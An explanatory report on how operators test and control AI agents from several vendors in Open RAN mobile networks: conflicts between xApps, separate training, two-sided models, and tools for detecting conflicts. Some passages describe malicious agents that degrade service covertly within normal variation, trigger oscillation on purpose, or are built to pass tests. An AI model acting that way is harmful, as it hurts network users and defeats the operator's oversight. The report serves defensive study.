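# AI agents from several vendors in telecom networks: risks of untrusted models and how they are tested and controlled

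## What is a multivendor mobile network, and where do AI agents act in it?

A multivendor mobile network is a phone network whose equipment and control software come from several suppliers that do not share their internal designs. The operator, the company that sells the phone service, buys and connects the parts and is responsible to customers for the service. Agents are software that measures how busy each site in the network is, predicts what comes next and changes settings without a person approving each step. Many are small numerical models with one narrow job, while some newer ones contain a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. When an agent comes from an outside supplier, the operator has to decide how much of the network it may affect, even though the operator may have no way to see how the supplier trained it.

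Most research on this problem concerns Open RAN, a way of building the radio part of a network from interchangeable pieces. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, a consortium of operators, vendors, integrators and academic institutions, writes the specifications. By October 2026 they comprised 162 technical documents, according to the alliance's *News & Events* page. The architecture has a designated place for control software from third parties, meaning companies that neither run the network nor make the platform the software runs on.

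### The base station and its parts

A phone connects to the network by radio through a base station, which consists of antennas on a mast or roof and the computers that drive them. Each base station serves one or more cells. A cell is the area that a base station covers on a given frequency. An operator's base stations together form its radio access network, or RAN. The RAN connects phones to the core network, which checks subscriptions and carries calls and data onward.

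The base station shares out the radio spectrum among phones many times a second, a task called scheduling. It also resends data that arrived damaged, points its beams toward users, sets up connections, and hands a moving phone over to a neighbouring cell before the signal fades.

O-RAN divides this work among three units, defined in the *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) republished as its own specification. The radio unit sits near the antenna, converts digital signals to radio waves and back, and is always a physical box. The distributed unit handles scheduling and resending, and can make these decisions in less than 10 milliseconds. The central unit manages connections and handovers, with separate parts for control messages and users' data. Because the links between the units follow published interfaces, an operator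 can buy the radio unit from one company and the distributed unit from another.

### Two controllers and four interfaces

O-RAN adds two platforms for control software above the base stations, each called a RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). The near-real-time RIC runs control loops of between 10 milliseconds and 1 second and hosts applications called xApps. The non-real-time RIC works on timescales above 1 second and hosts applications called rApps. It is part of the Service Management and Orchestration (SMO) layer, which the operator uses to manage the whole RAN. Control loops faster than 10 milliseconds run in the base station. A research group within the O-RAN ALLIANCE has proposed a third, real-time controller for that range, but according to *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025), the specifications do not yet define one.

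Four interfaces matter for following an agent's decision:

- R1 connects rApps to the non-real-time RIC, and through it an rApp obtains network data and submits policies.
- A1 carries guidance from the non-real-time RIC down to the near-real-time RIC.
- E2 connects the near-real-time RIC to the central and distributed units, with measurements going up and control actions coming down.
- O1 is the management link between the SMO and the rest of the RAN, for fault reports, performance counters and configuration changes.

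ETSI requires the base station to keep serving phones if the near-real-time RIC fails, although some optimisation may stop. This limits the damage from a crash, but it gives much less protection against a RIC that keeps running and sends bad instructions, because the RIC can override any behaviour the base station exposes to it over E2.

A1 policies, though described as guidance, take precedence over the stored configuration within which they operate, and a policy can apply to a single phone. A third-party rApp with permission to issue policies can therefore override choices made by the operator's engineers. The override is temporary, and the policy disappears when the near-real-time RIC restarts.

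The loops run at the same time. According to ETSI's architecture description, stability for any one task depends on the slower loop being significantly slower than the loop beneath it. As in other control systems, if the upper controller changes the target before the lower one has settled, each ends up reacting to the other's unfinished adjustments.

### One decision, from forecast to handover

*Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) gives the example of an rApp that predicts congestion and moves load to other frequency bands before the congestion occurs. O-RAN's documents describe most of the path such a decision takes down through the network.

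Suppose mobile traffic builds up around a railway station in the early evening. The base stations report over O1 how many users are active in each cell, how much spectrum is in use and how many handovers have failed. The rApp reads these figures through R1. If they are too coarse, the non-real-time RIC can request more specific measurements. The rApp's model then forecasts that one cell will run short of capacity, and the rApp generates an A1 policy.

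ETSI's *Non-RT RIC & A1/R1 interface* (2025) gives sample policies for a phone that has both a voice call and a data connection in an area with four cells. The first policy assigns the voice call to cell B, a large, low-frequency cell, with the keyword "Shall". The second marks cells A and B as "Avoid" for the data connection and the smaller cells C and D as "Prefer". In another example, a policy keeps between 50 and 70 percent of a fast-moving phone's traffic on a single cell. Each policy specifies a target (a phone, a group of phones or a type of service) and a desired outcome, but not how to achieve it.

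The xApp determines how to carry out the policy. *Near-RT RIC Application Requirements*, an undated draft from the open-source community O-RAN SC, describes a traffic-steering xApp that receives such a policy. The xApp subscribes to cell performance reports from each central unit in its area and uses them to calculate congestion scores. The draft gives no formula for the scores, only the placeholder "???HOW???". In a commercial product, a vendor's own model would do this calculation, and the operator might never see the model.

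Once the xApp has decided on an action, the near-real-time RIC sends it over E2. ETSI's *O-RAN Use Cases Detailed Specification* (2025) gives starting a handover as an example. The central unit then instructs the phone to switch cells, which the user doesn't notice if all goes well. The non-real-time RIC keeps monitoring the counters and deletes the policy when the conditions for it no longer hold.

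The rApp, the RIC platform, the xApp and the base station involved in this handover may each come from a different company, and none of those companies needs to have seen another's code. Only the operator, which may have written none of the code itself, can watch the whole chain.

### What the agents control

Besides steering traffic, a learned controller, one whose rule came from machine learning, can set handover thresholds, which determine how much better a neighbouring cell must be before a phone moves to it. A threshold that is too low makes phones bounce between cells, and one that is too high causes dropped calls. In ETSI's detailed use cases, both RICs can reset handover and coverage parameters based on a model's output. A controller can also adjust antenna tilt. Tilting an antenna downward shrinks its cell and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but can leave a coverage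 gap between them. *Managing O-RAN Networks* (2024), a tutorial on writing xApps, also lists transmit power, modulation schemes and scheduling algorithms.

Other controllers divide the network's capacity into slices, each reserved for one class of traffic or customer, such as a factory's machines. When the shares are fixed, some slices are half used while others run short. O-RAN SC's *5G RAN Slice PRB Prediction* addresses this with an rApp that forecasts how much spectrum each slice will need. Energy-saving applications switch whole cells off when demand is low and on again when it returns. If they forecast demand wrongly, the result can be worse than a slow download, because a phone that only the switched-off cell could reach has no service.

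All of these models produce numbers or on-off decisions. Language models are mostly used higher up, where the work involves text and a few seconds' delay does little harm. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Open RAN*, built a system in which a language-model rApp turns an operator's plain-language goals into A1 policies with a fixed format. Three xApps then enforce the policies through a deterministic loop, which keeps the language model's reasoning out of real-time control. *Multi-Agentic AI for Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* uses three language-model agents to generate and coordinate rApp policies, on the grounds that manual development scales poorly as the number of xApps grows.

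Those two are research systems. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *AI-driven network intelligence is moving from experimentation to industrial-scale deployments!* (2026) reports that operators already use AI to configure networks, detect anomalies, trace faults to their causes and make repairs automatically. It does not separate language models from other kinds of AI, and it lists AI agents among the challenges still to solve. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, says language models have sped up the adoption of agents across operations. But its *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* (2026) finds that most existing agent systems, built for general-purpose software, fall short in telecom on real-time operation, reliability and working across vendors.

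Operators have also put most of their AI outside the network. Only 16 percent of deployments target network uses, according to GSMA's *Scaling Telco AI from Ambition to Reality*, and the rest are mainly in customer service and enterprise functions. Language-model agents that act on live radio networks are still fairly unusual.

### The single-vendor network

Traditionally, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group, one company supplied every component of the base station as well as the network manager. Riggio adds that the vendor and operator validated the software within a closed relationship, and that it went through extensive certification. A single vendor could test its energy-saving and load-balancing functions together in the laboratory before shipping either, and if they conflicted in the field, the operator knew which company was responsible.

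Earlier generations of mobile networks already had self-organising functions that adjusted handovers and balanced load, and these functions sometimes clashed. 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks, specified a coordination function to prevent and resolve these conflicts. It left vendors to implement the self-organising functions themselves, and ETSI's detailed use cases present the O-RAN version partly as a remedy for the problems operators had with vendor-specific designs.

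The operator of a single-vendor network could not necessarily inspect what it had bought either, but the vendor it relied on had access to all of the controllers. In a multivendor network, there may be no company with that access. According to *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), a study of conflicts between O-RAN applications, one consequence is that xApps are harder to train together. Researchers have used joint training to teach xApps to cooperate, but it takes coordination that cannot be relied on in O-RAN when each vendor trains its applications separately.

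### What "untrusted" means

In this report, an agent is untrusted when the operator cannot verify how its maker trained it or how it will behave in the network. Even an excellent agent from an honest company can be untrusted in this sense.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE requires vendors to sign their applications and to supply a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, with every delivery. A valid signature shows who released the package and that nobody has altered it since. The signature and the list help an operator check what it has received, but they don't show how the model inside will behave in conditions unlike its training data, such as the night of an unusual concert.

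Riggio lists five threats to the non-real-time RIC, one of which is a benign rApp with more access than its job requires. According to Riggio, monitoring for unusual behaviour cannot reliably detect this threat because everything the rApp does is authorised. The operator has to set narrower permissions before the rApp starts. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's commitment to "zero trust" follows similar reasoning. Zero trust means that software is not trusted just because it is inside the network, and that each component receives only the access it needs.

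The definition is broad and probably covers nearly all commercial software. The label is still useful for network agents because operators have poor visibility into them and the agents have the power to act. Unlike a spreadsheet program, a misbehaving agent can switch off a cell. An operator can reduce an agent's power to act even when it can do little about the poor visibility.

### Interaction, fault and malice

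An untrusted agent can harm a network in three ways. The first is interaction, where agents that each work as their makers intended interfere with one another. Brach del Prever and colleagues ran one xApp that maximises throughput and another that saves energy, first separately and then together. When run together, the xApps kept changing the spectrum allocation in opposite directions. Throughput was about half what the first xApp achieved alone, and the network used more spectrum than it did under the second alone, so neither achieved its goal.

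A fault, by contrast, lies within a single agent or its settings, such as a bug, unrepresentative training data or a mistyped threshold. The line between a fault and an interaction is not always clear. *Misconfiguration in O-RAN* (2024) uses conflicting xApps as its case study, which makes sense if running them together counts as the mistake. A workable test for a fault is whether the agent would still do harm with the others switched off.

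Malice requires a person who means harm, either at the vendor or outside it, such as an intruder in the vendor's build system. Riggio describes how a malicious rApp could slightly bias handover thresholds for a long time, degrading service for chosen users while staying within normal variation.

The three causes can look identical to the operator. Brach del Prever and colleagues mention one xApp that hands users over to a cell just as another turns that cell off to save energy. Each application may have acted correctly for its own goal, the energy saver may have misjudged the load, or its maker may have built it to shut cells down at bad moments. The performance counters would show the same dropped connections in each case, but the operator would need different evidence to identify each cause. Interaction shows up only when the applications run together, and perhaps neither maker can arrange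 that. Tests of one application can expose a fault if they cover enough conditions. A passed test is weaker evidence against malice, because the maker may have built the application to pass. The causes can also combine. Riggio's list of attacks includes an rApp that deliberately makes the near-real-time RIC's control loops oscillate.

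## How can controllers that each work well harm the network together?

Control loops can also oscillate by accident. Two applications that passed all their makers' tests can still undo each other's work, because each changes the conditions the other measures. Engineers met this problem in 4G networks about a decade before Open RAN, and a case from that period is still the standard example.

### Load balancing against handover optimisation

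Engineers retuned base stations by hand in early mobile networks. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, traces the first formal definitions of conflict to the self-organising functions of 4G. One of these functions, load balancing, moves phones out of crowded cells, and another, handover optimisation, is meant to prevent failed handovers. Both can adjust the cell individual offset, the number of decibels the network adds to a cell's measured signal strength when comparing it with a neighbour's.

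Suppose a phone near the edge of crowded cell A receives A at −95 dBm and the less busy cell B, on the same frequency, at −98 dBm. (Numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal.) The phone switches cells only if the other cell leads by more than 2 decibels. A leads by 3, so the phone stays on A. The load balancer then lowers A's offset by 6 decibels, so A counts as −101 dBm. B now leads by 3 decibels, and the phone moves to B.

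This relieves cell A, but the phone now uses the weaker of two signals while the stronger one interferes. Some phones in this position lose their connection. A connection that fails just after a handover suggests the handover came too early, so the handover optimiser raises A's offset back to zero. A leads by 3 again, the phones return, and the cell fills up. The load balancer then lowers the offset again.

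The functions conflict even though neither has a bug, because the offset can hold only one value. Each new command erases the previous one, and the function that sent the earlier command isn't notified. As Wadud and colleagues describe, when that function doesn't detect the improvement it was programmed to expect, it tries again in the next control cycle. The loop could continue even if the functions used separate settings. If the load balancer uses one setting to speed up handovers, connection failures rise, and the optimiser can respond by tightening another setting, which makes it harder to move users out of the crowded cell.

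A vendor with access to both functions could fix this. The survey describes a 2014 design that divided control of the offset between the two functions, and a 2018 design that kept the load balancer within limits that were safe for handovers.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN ALLIANCE distinguishes three types of conflict between applications. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter, as in the conflict over the cell offset. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) examines another example, in which a coverage xApp and an energy-saving xApp both set a base station's transmit power. The platform can recognise a direct conflict from the commands alone, because both set the same parameter.

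In an indirect conflict, the applications set different parameters that are known to affect each other or the same performance indicator. For instance, antenna tilt and cell offset both shift the boundary at which phones change cells. An xApp that tilts an antenna can move a boundary that another xApp has just set through the offset. Engineers can record this dependence in advance.

An implicit conflict also involves different parameters, but nobody has recorded the link between them. In *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) give the example of a load balancer that pushes users out of a crowded cell while an energy saver reduces transmit power in the neighbouring cells. The users arrive in cells that have just become weaker, so their signal is poor and more handovers fail.

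The distinction between indirect and implicit conflicts is unclear, and Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz complain that O-RAN's definitions make it hard to understand. Researchers also define implicit conflicts differently. Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ZODIAC*, call a conflict implicit when each application stays within its own limits but their combined actions break a hidden limit of the whole system. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, use the term when one parameter silently alters another. For example, an xApp that adjusts a cell's bandwidth also changes how much spectrum a slicing xApp has to divide.

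In the PACIFISTA study, Brach del Prever and colleagues treat the two types of conflict as the same thing, differing only in how much is known about them. This is probably the most useful reading for an operator. It means a conflict stops being implicit once somebody works out the dependence and writes it down, which has arguably already happened with the energy-saving example.

Implicit conflicts are the hardest to see. A direct conflict shows up in the command log, and software can check for an indirect one against a list of known dependencies. An implicit conflict shows up only as a worse performance indicator, after users have already had bad service. Every command in the log looks reasonable, the indicator could have dropped for many other reasons, and a small change in power may not cause failed handovers until seconds later. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz put the number of adjustable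 parameters at more than 2,000 per cell. They estimate that 20 xApps adjusting just five shared parameters create about 10,000 entries to check in every control interval.

These conflicts are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Most xApps are closed source, running several together doesn't guarantee a conflict, and operators can't provoke failures in a live network to study them. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on synthetic data, and Wadud and colleagues found that the literature lacks both labelled datasets and end-to-end evaluations of implicit conflicts.

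Most of this work concerns applications on the same controller. But an xApp can also act against an rApp's policy, many times before the slower rApp issues a new one. Applications on two separate near-real-time RICs can conflict as well, for example when the RICs manage cells that share spectrum. The survey found no O-RAN specification for resolving conflicts between RICs.

### How much damage a conflict does

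Brach del Prever and colleagues ran their experiments on Colosseum, an emulator that connects software radios through simulated radio conditions. They recreated part of Rome with one base station and six phones within 50 metres of it. The base station had 10 MHz of spectrum, divided into 50 resource blocks, the units in which it shares out capacity. The phones belonged to three slices: broadband, low-latency and machine-type. Broadband phones received a constant 4 Mbps, and the others averaged less than 0.1 Mbps.

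When the throughput xApp ran alone, the broadband phones got a median of about 4 Mbps, roughly their full demand. When the energy-saving xApp ran alone, it kept the broadband allocation near 5 of the 50 blocks. Together they produced the oscillation and halved throughput described earlier.

The team also kept one application running for eight minutes and changed the one running alongside it every two minutes. The swings were larger when the two applications' preferred allocations differed more. Even between applications with similar goals, conflict cut broadband throughput by 16.4 percent. For a pair with opposed goals, the paper reports a loss of 31.8 percent, which its abstract rounds to "up to 30%". The same pair lost about half its throughput in the other comparison, so a third to a half is a fairer summary of the loss.

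These "throughput" and "energy-saving" applications were stand-ins with no trained model. Every 250 milliseconds, each drew a new allocation at random around a fixed average, regardless of what the other had done. "Similar goals" here means similar averages. The experiment measures the damage from two applications repeatedly overwriting one setting, but does not test applications that adapt to each other. The team also profiled three xApps trained with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Those three conflicted little, but they all had the same goal.

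Whether an interaction counts as harm can also depend on the slice. In the similar pair, the application that reduced broadband's capacity also gave the low-latency slice 51 percent more blocks, and that slice's queue of waiting data shrank by 84 percent. An operator with a factory's machines on that slice might welcome the change.

A follow-up paper, *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026), examines timing. The experiments used one base station, three phones and two xApps that followed simple rules, one adding three blocks at a time and the other removing three. Two xApps that act equally often can make a setting oscillate. If one acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5 seconds, the faster one prevails. The paper's approximation weights each xApp by how often it acts, so with intervals of 2 and 10 seconds the faster one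 gets five-sixths of the weight. This conflict may be harder to notice than oscillation, because the setting looks steady while one of the xApps has almost no effect.

Brach del Prever and colleagues also found in the follow-up that a large disagreement over spectrum can lead to a smaller difference in service. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two xApps' allocations differed by 0.59, but their throughput differed by only 0.23. They attribute this to the radio conditions and traffic in the test, where demand never exceeded 2 Mbps per phone.

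These experiments show that the harm can be large, and the mechanism should carry over to any network in which the latest command wins. But their percentages are a poor guide to how large the harm usually is. Both experiments used a single base station, so there were no handovers and the 4G loop described above could not have occurred. Six phones close to a mast also have unusually good reception. A real network might have enough spare capacity to hide the conflict, or it might pass the disturbance on to neighbouring cells. The experiments also tested only pairs of applications, whereas Wadud and colleagues cite designs for RIC clusters that could host hundreds of xApps.

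### Why separate training makes conflicts worse

The 4G functions mostly followed fixed rules, so an engineer who could see two functions' rules could work out where they would clash. Conflicts between learned controllers are much harder to predict. As Wadud and colleagues explain, the relationship between a controller's settings and its performance indicator is learned during training, so nobody can fully catalogue the conflicts at design time.

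Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz model the network with a short equation that helps to show what goes wrong:

k(t+1) = f(p(t), w(t))

Here p(t) is the list of all the network's settings at time t, w(t) covers outside influences such as traffic and radio conditions, and k(t+1) is the resulting set of performance indicators. The function f describes how the network responds.

Each controller sets only a few entries in p. During training, the other entries may stay at their default values, in which case the controller learns what its actions do at those values. In the operator's network, other vendors' controllers change those entries, often in response to the same indicators. The same action can then have a different result, even though f has not changed.

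Suppose a vendor trains an energy-saving controller in a simulator with no load balancer. In the simulator, a cell that empties at ten in the evening stays empty, so the controller learns to switch it off. In the real network, a load balancer sends users to that cell because it is empty. The controller still predicts that the cell will stay empty, as it did in the simulator, and switches it off, so some users lose their connection.

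The vendor could retrain the energy saver on data from the live network, so that it learns to keep the cell on when a neighbour is crowded. But the load balancer may have learned from data collected before this change, when the energy saver tended to switch off quiet cells, so it may now be too cautious about using them. If its maker retrains it, the conditions that the energy saver learned from change again. Machine-learning researchers call such an environment non-stationary, meaning that the consequences of an action change over time, here because the other controllers change.

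Testing has trouble keeping up with the number of combinations and updates. Twenty applications form 190 pairs, and after an update to one application, earlier test results for 19 of those pairs may no longer hold. These counts exclude effects that appear only when three applications run together. According to industry analysts cited by Wadud and colleagues, more than 50 independent vendors are building commercial xApps and rApps. Each vendor releases updates for its own reasons and may not know which other products its customers run.

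The argument has some experimental support. The survey describes a 2022 study in which a power-control application and a resource-allocation application worked better when trained together than when trained separately. The survey also reports that joint training adds communication between the applications and is hard to extend to large numbers of them. The experiments in the previous part can't show how much damage retraining does, because their conflicting applications never learned. The follow-up's forecasts assume that each application behaves much the same alongside others as it does alone, and Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall when applications react strongly to each other.

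Retraining can also help. A controller that learns from live data may adapt to its neighbours if they stay the same for long enough. In a multivendor network, though, no one is clearly responsible for keeping them the same.

### Models with one half in the phone

Controllers that act on the same network can interfere with each other. A different problem arises when two companies' models have to work together as halves of one system.

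A base station with several antennas can aim its signal at a phone, but to aim well it needs to know how the signal arrives. Often only the phone can measure this, so it sends back a description, called channel state information, which uses up capacity and goes out of date as the phone moves. To shorten the description, a neural network in the phone (the encoder) can compress it into a small number of bits, and another in the base station (the decoder) reconstructs it. Engineers call the pair a two-sided model.

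With conventional feedback, a standard defines what each pattern of bits means. A neural encoder develops its own code during training, and a decoder trained with a different encoder can't be expected to interpret it. Training the encoder and decoder together solves this, but the phone maker and the base-station maker would have to expose their models, which both companies regard as trade secrets. A base station must also serve phones from many makers.

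Korpi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a way around this in *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning*, with Qualcomm as the phone maker and Nokia Bell Labs as the network maker. Qualcomm first trained an encoder together with a temporary decoder. It then ran hundreds of thousands of channel descriptions through the encoder and gave Nokia both the descriptions and the resulting codes. Nokia used these examples to train its own decoder, without either company seeing the other's model.

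The method lost very little accuracy. The encoder cut each report from 71,680 bits to 2,560. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, reconstructions from one of Qualcomm's encoders averaged 0.823 with Qualcomm's own decoder and 0.820 with Nokia's. Nokia also trained a single decoder for two encoders, with an extra input indicating which one had produced the code, and this scored 0.816. With a common decoder, the base station wouldn't have to store one for every phone maker. However, both encoders came from Qualcomm, so the test doesn't show how well the approach would work across rival phone makers.

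The team then put a prototype phone in a vehicle and measured download speeds at ten positions around a Nokia campus in New Jersey. Downloads were about 30 to 100 percent faster with the neural method than with Type I feedback, a conventional 5G format. The comparison somewhat favours the neural method, because the Type I system aimed the whole band in one direction while the neural system aimed each part of the band separately. Korpi and colleagues think this made little difference. Comparing the neural method with enhanced Type II, a conventional format that also works on parts of the band, would be a stricter test.

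Retraining is awkward here too. If the phone maker trains first, as in this demonstration, a new encoder generally needs a new or updated decoder. Training can also start with the decoder, which leaves the phone maker freer to update its encoder later. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Foundations of Two-Sided AI Models for 6G*, point out that the usual way of fine-tuning such a pair requires a lot of communication between vendors.

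3GPP is working on a common solution. Its work on two-sided models for Release 20 began in June 2025 and should continue through 2027, according to Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*. 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026) lists three options for training across vendors:

- 3GPP specifies a complete reference model, and each company trains its own half to work with it.
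- 3GPP standardises the encoder's structure, and companies exchange the trained parameters.
- 3GPP standardises the format of a dataset, and companies exchange examples, much as Qualcomm and Nokia did.

An identifier would let the phone and base station confirm that their halves belong together. Temcom, a trade publication, reports that in a separate trial of the reference-model option, a Qualcomm encoder worked with a decoder that the test-equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz had trained separately, and throughput was 51 percent higher than with Type I feedback.

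Many details were still open in 2026. In February, companies disagreed about how to round the encoder's output into bits. OPPO wanted to round each number separately, while Futurewei reported that rounding numbers in groups improved accuracy by about 4 percent. In May, 3GPP's *Ad-hoc minutes for NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026) still listed assumptions about the datasets for developing models as an open issue. Huang and colleagues also warn that, under the reference-model approach, vendors may have to wait for a new standard before they can use a better type of model.

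Even a matched pair can be hard to supervise. The phone can't check what the base station reconstructed, because it has the original description but not the decoder. The base station needs extra measurements to find out what the original was. If accuracy drops, the two halves may no longer suit the surroundings, or the radio signal may have become worse. Huang and colleagues list distinguishing these causes as an unsolved problem.

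## How can conflicts between vendors' controllers be detected and resolved?

Qualcomm and Nokia could make two separately trained models work together because both companies wanted the same result and agreed on what to exchange. Vendors whose controllers conflict usually have no such agreement, so the operator has to find and settle the conflicts itself. It can do this while the controllers are in training, before it installs them, or once they are running. Whether a method is practical depends largely on how much the vendor has to cooperate and whether the method still works after the vendor ships a retrained model.

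### Training controllers together

Controllers that learn together can adapt to each other before they reach a live network. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) describes team learning, a scheme that Zhang, Zhou and Erol-Kantarci tried on two xApps. It builds on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. An xApp estimates the long-term reward of each possible action in the current situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects the estimate after measuring the result.

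In team learning, each xApp learns to respond to the present situation, including the other xApp's planned action. For example, a power-control xApp could learn that raising power helps only when the other xApp is about to give the cell more spectrum. Compared with independent training, team learning raised throughput and reduced the number of dropped packets.

This works only if the vendors build their xApps for it. Each xApp has to interpret its partners' announcements, and its decision logic has to change with the number of partners. If each xApp has ten possible actions, two xApps must learn about 100 combinations and five must learn about 100,000. The vendors would also need a common training environment and a common format for announcing intentions. Companies that compete for the same operator have little reason to show each other how their products make decisions.

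Vendors could try exchanging recordings of their controllers' decisions, much as Qualcomm gave Nokia its encoder's codes, but the recordings may be a poor guide to how a controller would behave next to a new neighbour. An encoder gives the same code for the same input whichever decoder receives it, whereas a controller's recorded decisions depend on what its neighbours were doing at the time.

Joint training doesn't solve the retraining problem either, because updating one xApp can require retraining all the xApps trained with it. Joint training therefore suits one company's products much better than a marketplace of independent vendors. Adamczyk and Kliks consider cooperative learning a possible future direction, but they designed their own method to work with any xApp, however it was built.

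### Comparing applications before deployment

Brach del Prever and colleagues think an operator would give up too much by refusing to run an energy saver alongside a throughput maximiser, because the two don't always conflict. When few people are using the network, the throughput maximiser needs little spectrum either. Their system, PACIFISTA, estimates how much two applications conflict under particular conditions, so that the operator can decide whether to run both before installing them.

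The process starts in a sandbox, which can be an emulator, a digital copy of the network or an isolated piece of the real one. The operator runs each application there under a list of conditions that specify the base stations, the number of users, how they move and what traffic they generate. PACIFISTA records the settings the application chooses and the resulting performance. Other applications' settings can stay at their defaults or vary during the test.

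PACIFISTA uses these records to build a cumulative distribution for each setting and each performance indicator. The distribution, F(x), gives the share of samples at or below x. If F(10) is 0.8 for spectrum, the application assigned ten blocks or fewer in 80 percent of the samples. The team collected at least 3,000 samples per application and slice. For the application they checked, using more than 60,000 samples would have changed the distribution by less than 0.02 at any point.

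Next, PACIFISTA uses graphs to find where two applications could conflict. The graphs link each application to the parameters it sets, and link parameters to the other parameters and performance indicators they affect. The vendor lists its application's parameters in a manifest, a description file that comes with the software. Two applications can conflict if they set the same parameter, or different parameters that affect each other or the same indicator. Software can infer some of these links from network data, but PACIFISTA will overlook a conflict if the link that would reveal it is missing.

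The graphs show only that a conflict is possible. To estimate its size, PACIFISTA compares the two applications' distributions, F₁ and F₂, in two ways. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) distance is the largest vertical gap between the curves:

K-S = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

The integral distance uses the whole area between them, where L is the width of the range of x:

INT = √[ (1/L) ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx ]

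Suppose a base station has 50 blocks of spectrum to assign, so L is 50. One application always gives a slice 5 blocks, and another always gives it 10. The first curve jumps from 0 to 1 at 5, and the second jumps at 10. The gap between the curves is 1 from 5 to 10, so the K-S distance is 1. The area between them is 5, so the integral distance is √(5/50), or about 0.32.

If the second application instead always assigns 45 blocks, the K-S distance is still 1, because the two applications still never assign the same number. The area grows to 40, which raises the integral distance to √(40/50), or about 0.89. The K-S distance is good for detecting disagreement, but the integral distance is better for measuring how large it is. In tests by Brach del Prever and colleagues, two pairs of xApps had similar K-S distances for spectrum, 0.98 and 1.00, but integral distances of 0.49 and 0.81.

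Some settings, such as the choice between scheduling algorithms, have no numerical order. For these, PACIFISTA runs a chi-square test, a standard check of whether two sets of categories differ, and uses 1 minus the p-value as the distance. This is a questionable measure of severity because the p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. With enough samples, even a trivial difference scores close to 1.

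PACIFISTA then combines the distances for the performance indicators into a severity index, for instance by averaging them. One pair of test xApps had an integral distance of 0.29 for the amount of queued data and 0.13 for throughput, giving a severity of 0.21. An operator that cares most about a factory's low-latency slice can give that slice's indicators more weight.

Finally, the operator sets a tolerance between 0 and 1 and ranks the applications by priority. PACIFISTA first accepts every application that doesn't conflict with any other. It then goes through the rest in order of priority and adds an application only if the severity of its conflict with each application already accepted is within the tolerance.

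In the experiments, the severities between the first xApp and the other four were 0.21, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.59. If the first xApp has top priority and the tolerance is 0.25, only the second can run with it. This excludes the fifth xApp, and broadband throughput fell by almost a third when that one ran with the first. With a tolerance of 0.5 and the xApps ranked in order, the first four can all run together. The published table also gives a severity of 0.00 between the fourth and fifth xApps, which must be a mistake, because two xApps that behaved identically would have the same severity with the first.

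The tolerance is hard to choose. Because of the square root, a tolerance of 0.25 allows two fixed settings to differ by about 3 blocks out of 50, while 0.5 allows more than 12. The operator cannot tell from either number how much throughput it will lose. The team demonstrated the thresholds on the same five xApps whose losses it had already measured, so it is unclear how well a threshold would work for new ones.

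The distributions also leave out timing. Two applications could each assign 5 blocks half the time and 45 the other half, but always at opposite moments. Their distributions would be identical, so both distances would be zero, even though the applications never agree. Comparing distributions separately for each test condition reduces this problem but can't remove it.

PACIFISTA requires only an accurate manifest and a copy of the application that runs in the operator's sandbox, so the vendor can keep the model secret. An update makes the old profile unreliable, and the operator has to test the new version under every condition. It doesn't have to retest the other applications, because it can compare the new distributions with the stored ones. Checking 20 applications against each other therefore takes 20 sets of sandbox runs instead of experiments on 190 pairs. Like the team's later forecasts,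 the comparison assumes that applications behave much the same together as alone.

### Checking commands while the network runs

Sandbox tests will miss some conflicts, and an operator may want to run two applications that conflict only occasionally. Adamczyk and Kliks therefore route all commands from xApps to base stations through a checkpoint inside the near-real-time RIC. One part of the checkpoint detects conflicts, and another decides whether to allow, change or block a command.

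To find direct conflicts, the detector keeps a log of the commands in force, including which xApp sent each command, which user or cell it applies to, what it changes and how long it should last. If a new command would change the same parameter as a logged command for the same user or cell, the detector reports a conflict before the new command takes effect.

The detector handles indirect conflicts in nearly the same way, using groups of related parameters. Antenna tilt and cell offset belong in one group, so if one xApp changes the tilt while an offset set by another xApp is in effect, the detector reports a possible conflict. The operator can define the groups by hand, take them from a standard or learn them from the network's performance.

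The detector can't catch implicit conflicts this way because nobody knows which parameters to group. Instead, it waits for a performance indicator to drop and looks for recent commands that correlate with the drop. It keeps a count for each suspect and reports the xApps involved when a count passes a threshold. By then, users have had bad service several times. An xApp that sends many commands might also collect counts because it is often active when something goes wrong.

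Adamczyk and Kliks tested the checkpoint in a simulated city with 19 base stations and 380 moving users. One xApp, the load balancer, changed cell offsets. The other, the handover optimiser, changed how much stronger a neighbouring cell's signal had to be, and for how long, before a user switched to it. When the two conflicted, the checkpoint favoured whichever xApp the operator had given priority.

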